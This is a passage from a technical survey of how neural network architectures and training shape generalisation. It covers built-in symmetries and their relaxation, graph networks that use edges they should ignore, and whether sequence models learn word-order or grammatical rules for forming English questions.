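On the four inputs in the dataset, the label equals both x₃ and x₁x₂. A network that is invariant to the sign of x₃ has to use x₁x₂, which has degree 2, while x₃ has degree 1. If the true rule is x₃, this network is right on those four inputs and wrong on the four missing from the dataset. An unconstrained network biased toward low-degree functions would tend to learn x₃.

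Wang and colleagues used an example like this in 2023 to argue that extrinsic symmetry can be harmful. They compared linear models, and the invariant one could classify at most three of the four points correctly. But a linear model can't represent x₁x₂, so the harm in their comparison comes from combining the symmetry with a very limited model.

Their experiments with neural networks are better evidence. In one, the classes were two spirals at different heights. An ordinary network could separate them with a horizontal plane, but a network that ignored the sign of the height had to learn the boundary between the spirals. As the share of such data grew, the network that ignored the sign did worse, while the ordinary one improved.

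They also changed the robot's sorting task so that the two sides of the workspace had different shades of gray, with ten ranges of shades alternating between left and right. A mirrored scene would have the shades on the wrong sides, so it never occurred, and the symmetric network could in principle use the shades to tell left from right. It succeeded in 71.5% of tests, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary convolutional network, which could tell left from right without the shades.

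The duck network's symmetry was close to a real one, while the robot's symmetry removed the distinction between left and right that its task depended on. Wang and colleagues leave to future work a general theory of when extrinsic symmetry helps.

### Position in images

Because convolutional networks have shift symmetry, a filter gives the same output for the same patch wherever it appears in the image. *An Intriguing Failing of Convolutional Neural Networks and the CoordConv Solution* (Liu, Lehman and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can cause serious trouble when a network receives two coordinates and has to mark the corresponding pixel in a blank 64 × 64 image.

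When a random part of the positions was held out, no convolutional network scored above about 86% on them, although the largest networks fitted all the training positions. When a whole quadrant was held out, accuracy there was almost zero. The proposed remedy, CoordConv, adds two input channels containing each pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates. With these, networks scored 100% in both tests after seconds of training instead of more than an hour. CoordConv makes the usual symmetry optional, because training can restore it by giving the extra channels zero weight.

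However, ordinary convolutional networks get some information about position. They usually surround an image with zeros so that the filters can operate at the edges. A filter can detect this border, and later layers can carry the information inwards. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, recovered position from the internal features of standard image networks and found that much of this information came from the zeros. Their symmetry is therefore only approximate, and these networks' use of position may depend on zeros that the designer added for another reason.

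### Testing data for a missing symmetry

Lawrence and colleagues propose a test of whether a dataset favors certain orientations. They apply a random transformation to each example in one half of the dataset and train a classifier to tell that half from the unchanged half. The classifier can't do better than 50% accuracy if every orientation is equally common, but it can approach 100% if every example has the same standard orientation.

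For a finite set of r transformations, accuracy can be at most 1 − 1/(2r), because one in r random transformations leaves the example unchanged. For quarter-turns, this limit is 87.5%. Lawrence and colleagues measured 86.9% on handwritten digits, so the digits nearly always have their usual orientation. On QM9, a collection of about 133,000 small molecules, the accuracy for three-dimensional rotations was 98.3%. This may be because the software that generated the molecular structures has an option that aligns them.

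The test doesn't use the labels, so it can't tell whether orientation matters for the task. To find out, Lawrence and colleagues compared training with and without random rotations. They predicted electric dipole moments in QM7b, another set of small molecules, and recognized digits and three-dimensional models of everyday objects (ModelNet40):

| | Dipole error (QM7b, lower is better) | Digit accuracy | Object accuracy (ModelNet40) |
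|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, original orientations | 100 | 98.8% | 78.1% |
| Same network, trained on random rotations and tested on original orientations | 52 | 97.6% | 62.0% |
| Network with built-in symmetry | 41 | 98.0% | 60.1% |
| Ordinary network, trained on original orientations and tested on random rotations | 161 | 40.7% | 16.9% |

All three datasets have strongly preferred orientations, but the symmetry halved the error on molecules and lowered accuracy on objects by 16 to 18 points. A second measure helps explain the difference. Lawrence and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the orientation alone, and compared the result with the same prediction after random rotation. For objects, orientation raised accuracy from 8.9% to 12.5%, a ratio of 1.4. For the molecular properties they report, the ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05.

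Lawrence and colleagues also realigned the QM7b molecules so that every dipole pointed along the same axis. The ratio rose to about 3.5, and the ordinary network now did better than the equivariant one. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between datasets, because only the alignment differed. They don't give a ratio above which a symmetry stops being useful.

Even if a molecule's orientation carries no information about its label, that doesn't explain why the symmetry *helps* on molecules that are already aligned. Lawrence and colleagues hypothesize that it helps because small groups of atoms occur in many orientations even when whole molecules don't. A network with the symmetry could then use what it learned from a fragment in one orientation for the same fragment in another. When they applied their first test to fragments of QM9 molecules, accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 98.3%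 for whole molecules.

Dropping the symmetry can also cause a problem, as the last row of the table shows. The ordinary network recognized 78.1% of objects in their usual orientation, but only 16.9% after random rotation. It had used orientation as a by-product feature, much as the networks in the previous section used backgrounds. If a fallen chair should still count as a chair, the ordinary network learned the wrong rule, even though it was the more accurate one in the first row.

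### Relaxing the constraint

A compromise is to add an unrestricted part to each layer of an equivariant network:

output = symmetric part(x) + λ · unrestricted part(x).

The symmetry is exact when λ = 0, and a larger λ allows more deviation. Some methods keep the unrestricted part permanently, so that the network can represent a target that lacks the symmetry. Others use it only during training and then reduce λ to zero.

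Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, compare the two approaches using a cheaper version, which adds a position code to the input instead of extra layers. One test used an image transformer that is nearly invariant to cyclic shifts, in which whatever leaves the picture on one side returns on the other. Real photographs don't have this symmetry, because a shift can cut an object in two at the border. Accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over two runs, was:

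| Position code | Original photographs | Shifted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| In training and testing | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| In training only | 71.1% | 71.1% |

Keeping the code gained 0.8 points on the original photographs, and removing it after training still left a gain of 0.5 points. Most of the gain therefore remained even when the final network had the symmetry, and seems to have come from easier training. The same happened in forecasts of smoke plumes, which have an approximate fourfold rotational symmetry. A permanent code reduced the prediction error from 0.812 to 0.796, and a temporary one reduced it to 0.798.

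Relaxing a symmetry constraint can help even when the task has the symmetry. Michaeli and colleagues also trained a rotation-equivariant network on ModelNet40 objects, which were randomly rotated in both training and testing. Adding a temporary code raised the network's accuracy from 67.5% to 79.6%. An improvement after relaxing a constraint is therefore weak evidence that the task lacks the symmetry.

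*A Tale of Two Symmetries* (Xie and Smidt, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Two hidden units with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive the same updates, so they stay identical for the rest of training. The weight settings with two identical units therefore form a barrier that gradual training can't cross. This does no harm in an unconstrained network, because swapping the two units turns any network on one side of the barrier into an equivalent network on the other.

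An equivariant network may not allow that exchange, because the exchange can break its pattern of shared weights. The two sides of the wall can then contain different functions, and training that starts on the wrong side can't reach the best one, even though the network can represent it. Xie and Smidt prove that such walls can create separate minima in networks whose transformations rearrange the hidden units. In small experiments where a perfect fit was possible, temporarily removing the constraint sometimes solved the problem.

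Permanently relaxing the symmetry has the same risk as having none. Michaeli and colleagues tested a variant of another ModelNet40 network that received the object's pose as an extra input. Its accuracy was 88.0% on objects in the standard orientation, compared with 83.7% for the strictly equivariant version. When they applied a rotation that the pose input didn't record, the variant's accuracy fell to 14.8%, while the strict version's was 83.6%.

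Designers can also leave the constraint out and train on randomly transformed examples, which encourages the network to follow the symmetry without forcing it to. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a transformer trained this way follows the exact symmetry when predicting the properties of atomic structures. They compared the error due to imperfect symmetry with the total prediction error. The network learned the symmetry of energies best, with a median ratio of 10%, compared with 26% for stresses and 31% for forces.

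### Does relaxation have to fit the data?

Many methods adjust the amount of relaxation to the data, assuming that each task has a suitable level. Jeong, Jang and Kim (2026) question this assumption in *Asymmetry Tunneling Beyond Adaptive Equivariance Relaxation*. They attached an unrestricted side path to a strictly equivariant network and added its output only at the end. The side path could not directly influence the main network's training, and a multiplier reduced its output as the training loss fell. They then measured the size of the side path's remaining contribution.

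In a simulation of charged particles, where the symmetry holds, the contribution shrank to 0.8% of the size of the main network's signal, and the prediction error hardly changed. In recordings of people running, it stayed at 35%, and the error fell from 33.9 to 22.8. A method that adapts the relaxation to the data had reached 23.8. The equivariant network alone predicted a person running almost on the spot, but the combined network recovered the forward movement. For pedestrians, the error fell at some locations and rose at others.

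Jeong and colleagues conclude that capturing a missing symmetry doesn't require adaptive control. Their results suggest that a separate control mechanism is unnecessary, but the amount of relaxation still depended on the data. Where the side path remained active, its raw output grew as the multiplier shrank, so ordinary training adjusted how much the path contributed.

The side path also gives the network more capacity, which could explain some of the improvement. In a test with scanned objects, the side path raised accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7% when the objects kept their vertical axis. When the objects were randomly rotated in every direction during both training and testing, accuracy still rose from 78.5% to 79.5%. If those rotations were uniform, orientation carried no information about the label, so a rotational symmetry missing from the task can't explain the one-point gain.

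## Graph networks that use a graph they should ignore

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join some of them. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. A graph neural network takes as input the edges and a list of features for each node. Some labels don't depend on the edges. A molecule's mass depends only on its atoms. Many graph networks can exactly represent a rule that ignores the edges, unlike the networks in the previous section whose symmetry ruled out the target. But training often leads these graph networks to a rule that uses the edges.

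### How a layer combines a node with its neighbours

In a common type of graph network, each layer replaces the features hᵢ of node i with

σ( W₁hᵢ + W₂ Σⱼ hⱼ + b ),

where the sum runs over the neighbours of node i, σ is the activation function and b is a constant. We can call W₁ the self weights and W₂ the neighbour weights. To label a whole graph, the network typically adds up the final features of all its nodes and computes the label from the total.

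If W₂ is zero in every layer, the edges have no effect on the output, so the network can represent a rule that ignores the graph. Not every graph network can do this. The graph convolutional network (GCN), for example, applies the same weights to a node and to its neighbours, so it can't ignore the neighbours without also ignoring the node itself.

### Labels that don't depend on the graph

In *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2024) tested whether training finds the solution with zero neighbour weights. In their "Sum" task, each graph had 20 nodes with 128 random features each. The label was the sign of a fixed weighted sum of each node's features, added up over all the nodes. An edge joined each pair of nodes with probability one half, regardless of the features, so the edges carried no information about the label.

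A one-layer network trained on these graphs reached 94.5% accuracy on new ones. The same network reached 97.5% when the researchers removed all the edges. The network could have computed this better solution with the edges present by setting W₂ to zero, but training did not find it.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues then kept the node features and changed only how they drew the edges. A network that ignored the graph would have done equally well each time, but accuracy varied considerably. It was highest on *regular* graphs, where every node has the same number of neighbours. On every type of graph that had edges, the neighbour weights ended up larger overall than the self weights. Four other kinds of graph network showed similar trends, as did a task with labels for single nodes.

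### A linear example

A very small network shows how this happens. Suppose it has one layer, no activation function and one feature x per node, and the target is the plain sum S of that feature over all nodes. A node's feature enters the network's total once through the self weight w₁, and once through the neighbour weight w₂ for each neighbour the node has:

output = w₁ Σᵢ xᵢ + w₂ Σᵢ (number of neighbours of i) · xᵢ.

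If every node in the training graphs has three neighbours, this equals (w₁ + 3w₂)S, so any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit every example perfectly. These include (1, 0), with which the network doesn't use the graph at all, and (0, ⅓), with which it doesn't use each node's own feature.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. Here w₂ has three times the effect of w₁, so it grows three times as fast. If both start at zero, w₂ always equals 3w₁, and training stops at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. Of all the perfect fits, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights, 0.1, compared with 1 for the solution that ignores the graph.

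In a star graph whose hub has the feature +1 and whose four leaves each have −0.5, the true sum is 1 − 2 = −1. The hub's output is 0.1 · 1 + 0.3 · (−2) = −0.5, and each leaf's is 0.1 · (−0.5) + 0.3 · 1 = 0.25. The network's total is therefore −0.5 + 4 · 0.25 = +0.5, which has the wrong sign. The hub has four neighbours, so the network counts its feature far more heavily than it should.

Averaging over the neighbours instead of summing doesn't help. On the same training graphs, both weights would end at 0.5, and the output for the star would be +1.25.

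### The same ratio in the paper's derivation

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that w₂ = r·w₁ when every training node has r neighbours. With r = 3, this gives the ratio in the example. Their proof is for classification rather than squared error. It uses an earlier theorem that gradient descent on separable classes tends towards the smallest weights that give a certain margin between the classes. In their experiments with one- and two-layer linear networks, the ratio converged to r.

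In classification, the weights keep growing, so their starting values eventually become negligible. With squared error, the starting values still matter, because w₂ − 3w₁ never changes during training. A network that starts at zero can therefore never reach (1, 0), although a network that starts at (1, 0) stays there.

The result also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's updates by the typical size of its recent gradients. In the example, it would change both weights about equally, and each would end near 0.25. The ratio would change, but the star's output would be +0.25, which still has the wrong sign.

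### What unlimited data can't fix

By the main negative theorem, a linear network trained on unlimited data from one distribution of graphs can mislabel at least a quarter of the graphs in another, even when both distributions have the same node features and the same labeling rule, which ignores the graph. The theorem assumes one layer, no activation function, no constant term and summation over the nodes.

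In the appendix's proof, the training graphs are regular and the test graphs are stars with a random hub, although the main text mentions isolated nodes instead. The features are normally distributed around zero. As a star grows to n nodes, the hub's contribution to the output grows like n, while everything else grows only like √n, so the hub alone determines the sign of the network's output. But one node out of n has hardly any influence on the true sum. The sign of the output therefore matches the sign of the true sum only about half the time, and the error in the limit is closer to a half than to a quarter.

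The abstract's claim that this happens "even with infinite data" is true, but those data consist entirely of regular graphs, on which the graph-free rule and the learned one give identical answers. Their answers can differ on irregular graphs. If we add the star to the training data in the example above, with its correct sum of −1, the weights must satisfy w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 and −w₁ + 2w₂ = −1. The only solution is (1, 0), so one irregular graph would be enough to correct the small network. This is another case of incomplete inputs, like the bit that never changed in training.

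The theorem also doesn't explain the drop from 97.5% to 94.5% in the Sum task, where the training graphs were irregular and the test graphs came from the same source. That drop must come from limited data.

### Why regular graphs do less harm

The linear formula suggests how limited data cause the problem. The network in effect receives two inputs, the plain sum of the features and a second sum that weights each node by its number of neighbours. On a regular graph, where every node has r neighbours, the second sum is r times the first and adds no information. Training then finds the same classifier it would find without any edges, even though the neighbour weights are large.

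On an irregular graph, the second sum also contains variation unrelated to the label, which the network can use to fit chance patterns in the training set. In the Sum task, nodes had 9.5 neighbours on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. With that many neighbours, the second sum was much larger than the first. A network can rely on a large input with small weights, as in the experiments where Hermann and colleagues amplified one feature.

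Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also prove that a linear network trained on unlimited regular graphs with r neighbours per node makes no classification errors on regular graphs with a different number, r′. Its output on those graphs is (1 + r·r′)w₁ times the sum of the features, and because 1 + r·r′ is always positive, the output keeps the correct sign. The size of the output can still be wrong: in the example, the network would output 0.1 + 3 = 3.1 times the true sum on a graph with ten neighbours per node.

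They then trained a linear network on graphs with five neighbours per node and tested it on others, all with 20 nodes:

| Test graphs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regular, 10 or 15 neighbours | 100% |
| Random edges, with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 | 100% |
| Preferential attachment (new nodes tend to join well-connected ones), 3 edges per new node | 98.0% |
| Preferential attachment, 15 edges per new node | 93.2% |
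| Stars | 75.9% |

The order fits the theory, but the accuracies are higher than it predicts. If the features are normally distributed around zero and w₂ is exactly 5w₁, accuracy should be about 66% on stars and about 87% on random graphs with edge probability 0.2. Perhaps the features had a different distribution, or the weights hadn't fully reached the predicted ratio.

Another theorem gives a condition under which the network still classifies an irregular graph correctly. It splits the network's output into the part a regular graph would produce and the part due to deviations from that graph, and requires the second part to be no larger than the first. Our star doesn't meet this condition, whichever regular graph we compare it with. All the correctly classified graphs in the experiment met it, but this only weakly supports the theory, because the condition is nearly the same as saying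 that the output has the correct sign.

### Making real graphs more regular

On real data, nobody knows in advance whether the edges matter, so deleting them could remove useful information. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues instead added edges between nodes with few neighbours, which reduced the relative variation in the number of neighbours to 80% or 50% of its original value. They marked the original edges with a 1 and the new edges with a 0.5 so that the network could distinguish them.

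They tried this with four architectures on 11 datasets, and the average score rose in all 44 comparisons. The results for GraphConv, which uses the layer described above, include:

| Dataset | No graph | Original graph | More regular graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins (enzyme or not) | 74.1 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
| Enzymes (six types) | 64.2 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| D&D (enzyme or not) | 77.5 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
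| NCI1 (effect on tumour growth) | 72.8 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| mol-hiv (a molecular property) | 69.5 | 78.2 | 80.9 |
| Reddit-B (type of online community) | 80.9 | 83.2 | 87.0 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for mol-hiv, where they measure how well the network ranks molecules. Most scores have a standard deviation of one to three points, so the one-point gap between the first two columns for Proteins means little. The gaps for Enzymes and D&D are larger, and on those two datasets even the best of the four architectures with more regular graphs did only about as well as the network without a graph.

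On Proteins, the network did better with the more regular graph than with either alternative. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues infer that the edges carry information that the network failed to exploit in their original form. That is plausible, but adding edges to make a graph more regular also shortens the paths between distant nodes, which other work had already found helpful. Adding the same number of edges at random would help separate the two explanations.

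### An independent test

In *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) ran a broader check on 13 datasets. In some versions of each dataset, they replaced every graph with an empty one, a complete one (every pair of nodes joined) or a random one. In others, they replaced the node features. They tuned three architectures on each version, ran the best one 100 times, and tested whether the scores differed between versions by more than chance.

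The original graph clearly beat every altered version on only three datasets: NCI1, MolHIV (the same data as mol-hiv) and COLLAB, a set of scientific collaboration networks. The empty graph beat the original on Enzymes, which agrees with Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, and random edges beat the real ones on D&D. But results on Proteins did not detectably differ between the original, empty and random graphs, so that dataset is poor evidence that a graph networks should ignore harms them.

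One of the three architectures was GCN, which can't ignore its graph. Some of the harm that Coupette and colleagues measured may therefore come from this constraint rather than from a tendency in training.

### Attention doesn't solve the problem by itself

A graph attention network (GAT) seems better able to ignore irrelevant neighbours. For each node, it divides a total attention weight of 1 among the node and its neighbours. To ignore the graph, it only has to give all the weight to each node's own features.

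Mustafa and Burkholz (2024), in *GATE*, tested this on a task that should be trivial. They took the edges of Cora, a network of scientific papers and citations, gave each node a random label from seven classes, and used that label as the node's only input feature. The network just had to copy its input. They also tested their own variant, GATE, which scores a node's own features and its neighbours' features with separate parameters. Accuracy on new nodes, measured when the training loss was lowest, was:

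| Layers | GAT | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 32.1% | 99.9% |

The two-layer GAT didn't fit all its training labels, so it partly resembles the networks that failed to learn the Game of Life. The five-layer GAT fit them all but still got two thirds of the new nodes wrong.

Mustafa and Burkholz trace the failure to how GAT scores edges. GAT uses the same parameters for both directions of an edge, so a change that makes node A attend less to node B tends to make B attend more to A. Suppressing attention in both directions requires large attention parameters, which are hard to reach because gradient descent approximately preserves a balance between the sizes of these parameters and of the other weights. The balance doesn't restrict a single-layer network in this way, which fits its near-perfect score.

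GATE can also make use of neighbours when they matter. When the labels depended on the features of nodes up to three steps away, a four-layer GATE reached 89.0%, compared with 75.9% for GAT. On real data, the gap between the two depends heavily on the rest of the design. On the roman-empire dataset, a bare GAT scored 26.1%, a network without the graph 65.1% and GATE 75.6%. GAT reached 80.9% in a different set-up with normalization and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer.

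### When the graph does help

A graph can improve the best possible prediction only if the edges contain information about the labels that the node features don't. *ASEHybrid* (2026) expresses this as I(Y; E | X), the information that the edges E add about the labels Y once we know the features X. This quantity is zero for molecular mass. Because the criterion concerns the best possible predictor, a positive value doesn't guarantee that a given network will benefit from the graph.

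The graph helped most clearly on NCI1, mol-hiv and the collaboration networks, where it improved scores in both sets of experiments. On mol-hiv, adding the graph raised GraphConv's score by almost nine points. Neighbours can also be informative because they tend to share a label. When the copying task used Cora's real labels, the five-layer GAT scored 85.5% instead of 32.1%, because mixing in the neighbours' features did less damage.

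Even where the graph helps, the network may not need to pass information along its edges. *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (2026) found that models using a few fixed descriptors of each graph's structure performed about as well as graph networks and transformers on several standard datasets. Changing the edges also does not improve performance on every graph in a dataset. *Performance Heterogeneity in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) recommends changing them only in the graphs where it does, which is a reason for caution about making all the graphs more regular.

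Bechler-Speicher and colleagues advise always training a version of the model without the graph too, and suggest penalising the neighbour weights when the graph probably contributes little. In the linear example, the smallest-weight solution would give the star the right sign only if the penalty on w₂ were more than six times the penalty on w₁.

*The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (2025) similarly recommends using the edges only when there is evidence that they improve predictions. But in the linear example, if every node in the test graphs had three neighbours, as in training, the versions with and without the graph would both be exactly right, so comparing their accuracy would not expose the error. If we know the label doesn't depend on the edges, a more direct test is to rewire them while keeping the node features fixed and see whether the network's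 prediction changes.

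## Sentence structure: rules based on word order or on grammar

The graph networks used edges that had nothing to do with the label. Networks that learn from sentences often make the opposite mistake by learning a rule about word order when the right rule depends on how the words group into phrases and clauses.

The usual test is the English yes-or-no question. The linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear the sentences that show the right rule for forming such questions, yet all of them learn it. He concluded that people have an innate bias towards rules based on grammatical structure. Researchers can test this argument on neural networks, whose design and training data they control.

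### Two rules for forming a question

To turn "the zebra does chuckle" into a question, we move the auxiliary verb "does" to the front: "does the zebra chuckle?" If a sentence has two auxiliaries, we need a rule for choosing one:

- *Move-first* moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- *Move-main* moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which is the right rule for English.

In "the newts do see my yak who does fly", both rules move "do", because the embedded clause "who does fly" comes at the end. They differ only when an embedded clause with its own auxiliary comes before the main one, as in "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The first auxiliary here is "don't", but the main clause is "your zebras do chuckle". The two rules therefore give:

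- Move-first: "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"
- Move-main: "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?"

For *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen generated 100,000 training examples from a 75-word vocabulary. A marker at the end of each sentence indicated whether the network should copy it or turn it into a question. Sentences like the one about the zebras appeared in training only as sentences to copy, so every training question fitted both rules. The networks then had to turn these sentences into questions, which is the disagreement test from the first section. Because the networks made many unrelated errors, McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each question, which is enough to tell "do" from "don't".

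### What recurrent networks learned

All the networks had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. McCoy and colleagues compared three recurrent designs, which process one word at a time: a simple recurrent network (SRN), the LSTM, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a close relative of the LSTM. Each came in three versions. One had no attention, one chose which input positions to consult without using their content, and one did use their content. The table gives the median percentage of questions that began with the main auxiliary, over 100 random starts:

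| | No attention | Attention by location | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | (failed the task) | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Most of these networks preferred move-first, but the pattern is hard to explain. Switching from location-based to content-based attention made the SRN more likely to choose the main auxiliary and the GRU much less likely. SRNs with content-based attention chose it anywhere from 17% to 90% of the time, depending on their random starting weights.

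McCoy and colleagues found one cause of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs. A GRU keeps the numbers in its memory between −1 and 1. An LSTM's main memory has no such limit, so it can more easily count words to track their positions. Adding a limit to the LSTM with attention by location raised its score from 5% to 43%, and removing the limit from the corresponding GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

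A second task showed that even the high scores didn't reflect a general preference for grammatical rules. The networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The right answer is "swims", which agrees with the subject, but a rule that uses the nearest noun gives "swim". The training sentences again fitted both rules. None of the nine recurrent networks had a median score above 4% on sentences where the two rules give different answers.

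### Building the tree into the network

McCoy and colleagues also tested networks that follow a sentence's parse tree, the diagram of how words form phrases and phrases form clauses. A tree encoder combines neighbouring words into phrases, and phrases into larger ones, up to the whole sentence. A tree decoder starts from the whole sentence and splits it into phrases, then words.

With a tree encoder and a tree decoder, the network chose the main auxiliary 99% of the time and the right present-tense verb 94% of the time. With only a tree encoder, it chose the main auxiliary 13% of the time. With only a tree decoder, it did so 90% of the time but failed to reproduce even familiar types of sentence correctly.

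The full tree network also depended on correct parse trees. When McCoy and colleagues gave it trees that always branched to the right, regardless of the sentence's grammar, its scores fell to 5% on questions and 7% on tense. An ordinary GRU that received the correct parse as brackets in the text scored 35% on questions and 0% on tense. An LSTM variant designed to form tree-like groupings by itself scored 5% on both tasks.

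The successful network had an advantage over the others, since it used correct parses of both the input and the output. For questions, the output's parse could even provide a clue to the answer, because the two rules leave different clauses without an auxiliary. But such a clue can't explain the tense result, because "swims" and "swim" produce the same tree.

### Preferences inferred from a handful of examples

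Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, used much simpler data to compare architectures. They trained networks on four strings, including "aaaabaaaa" with the answer "b". The networks could learn to output the middle symbol, which Kharitonov and Chaabouni call the hierarchical rule, or the fifth symbol, which they call the linear rule. For "aabaa", the middle symbol is "b" and the fifth is "a". With 100 runs per architecture, the percentages that followed a rule perfectly were:

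| | Middle symbol | Fifth symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0% | 100% |
| Transformer | 69% | 0% |
| LSTM with attention | 30% | 0% |
| LSTM without attention | 5% | 0% |

Many LSTMs followed neither rule perfectly, so Kharitonov and Chaabouni also measured how easily each architecture learned each one. They labelled the test strings by one rule, added them to the training data a few at a time, retrained the network after each addition, and summed its prediction errors on the next strings. A lower total means the network learns the rule more easily. For LSTMs without attention, the total was 31 for the middle-symbol rule and 62 for the fifth-symbol rule, so these networks favoured the middle-symbol rule too.

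These results seem to contradict the LSTMs' preference for move-first. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the difference to dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They used a rate of 0.5, while McCoy and colleagues used 0.1. But without dropout, Kharitonov and Chaabouni's LSTMs showed no significant preference for either rule, so dropout is at most part of the explanation.

A more basic difference between the tasks is that in every string Kharitonov and Chaabouni used, the middle symbol is also the rarer one, unless all the symbols are the same. A network could therefore answer correctly by counting symbols, without using their order or nesting. The result is good evidence that convolutional networks favor fixed positions in this task, but weaker evidence that transformers favor grammatical structure.

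The rule an architecture tended to learn also changed with the task. In another experiment, each network was trained on a single example with 40 input symbols and 40 output symbols. On inputs of other lengths, at least 99% of the LSTMs matched the length of the input, while more than 90% of the transformers and convolutional networks always produced 40 symbols. When the training example had length 10, no LSTM learned to match the input length perfectly.

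### Transformers that learn the grammatical rule late

Early tests on the question task suggested that transformers had the wrong bias. Petty and Frank reported in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) that transformers did best on familiar sentence types but strongly preferred the linear rule on new ones. They concluded that transformers' success with grammar comes mainly from huge training sets.

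*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. Researchers usually stop when accuracy on held-out examples no longer improves. Here the held-out questions fit both rules, so a network can score 100% on them long before it learns move-main. Murty and colleagues continued training for 300,000 steps. Average accuracy on the separating sentences rose from below 40% at the usual stopping point to a little under 90% for questions, and from below 50% to a little under 80% for tense. Researchers call such late improvement "grokking".

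The number of layers also mattered. Murty and colleagues trained transformers with two to ten layers, using ten random starts for each depth, and found that intermediate depths worked best. Earlier studies had used either one to three layers or twelve, which may partly explain their negative results.

Murty and colleagues also measured how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate each transformer's internal computation. The match was closest at the depth that generalised most successfully. But the best-fitting trees came to resemble the correct parses even in the networks that failed to generalise. A network can therefore contain information about grammatical structure and still use the wrong rule to form questions.

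### Predicting every word

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed that the earlier studies also differed in their training objective. Those with negative results used a sequence-to-sequence objective, which counts errors only in the output. Murty and colleagues used language modelling, in which the network predicts every word of the statement and the question from the words before it.

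Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, including English and German questions. They started from random weights because Mueller and colleagues had found that earlier training on ordinary text makes a network favour grammatical rules, much as meta-learning did in the first section. Nearly all the networks reached about 100% on familiar types of sentence, but only language modelling gave consistently good results on sentences that separate the two rules. On English questions, it averaged about 75% on these sentences, and some runs reached 100%. Transformers with the sequence-to-sequence objective also trained for 300,000 steps and still did badly, so longer training isn't enough by itself.

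The training objective had the same effect on a GRU, which learned the grammatical rule with language modelling but not with sequence-to-sequence training. This makes it hard to attribute the earlier failures to a defect in transformers.

One partial exception was an objective that trains the model to generate text like a language model but counts only errors in the output. It did as well as language modelling on German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, but its best average on English questions was 60%, with 12 layers. Training the model to predict the input words therefore helps but isn't always necessary.

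### Why the grammatical rule can be the simpler one

Moving the first auxiliary sounds simpler than finding the main clause. Ahuja and colleagues argue that it may not be simpler once the network has to predict whole sentences. They tested this by writing grammars that could generate the training sentences for a verb-agreement task. A hierarchical grammar builds phrases inside phrases, while a linear one adds one word after another. Each grammar's score is

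log probability of the grammar + log probability of the sentences given the grammar,

where grammars with fewer symbols and rules have a higher probability. This resembles the trade-off between description length and prediction that Marty and colleagues used for by-product features.

For a dataset with 120 types of sentence, the hierarchical grammar needed 38 rules and the linear one 63. The linear grammar fitted the sentences slightly better (−616 against −639), but it received a much larger penalty for complexity (−619 against −367). The hierarchical grammar therefore had the better total score (−1,006 against −1,235), and transformers trained on these sentences learned the hierarchical rule.

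With only 12 types of sentence, a very crude grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other scored best. Transformers trained on that dataset showed no preference between the two rules, which fits the explanation. But this compares only two datasets, which also differ in whether they contain relative clauses (like "that don't dance"). The grammar scores may predict what transformers learn, or the relative clauses may matter for some other reason.

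### Both rules in one network

A network can contain both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer after 15,000 training steps, when it got 30% of the separating questions right, and switched off some of its attention heads. Switching off one set of heads left a smaller network that scored 100% on these questions, while switching off a different set left one that scored 0%. Both smaller networks were still accurate on familiar types of sentence.

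Ahuja and colleagues used 100 separating questions to choose the heads, so the method used information that the original training lacked. But the same procedure failed on untrained networks, which suggests that training had produced both rules. The part that computed the linear rule remained even late in training, after the whole network had come much closer to following the grammatical rule.

When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that separate the two rules to the original 100,000, the whole network soon learned the grammatical rule perfectly. They could no longer find a part of it that computed the linear rule, even after trying 128 search settings.

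### Which sentences the network copies

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the objective, the training time and the questions in the training data fixed, and varied only the statements that the network had to copy. For each version of the data, they trained transformers from the same 50 random seeds, which determine things such as the starting weights.

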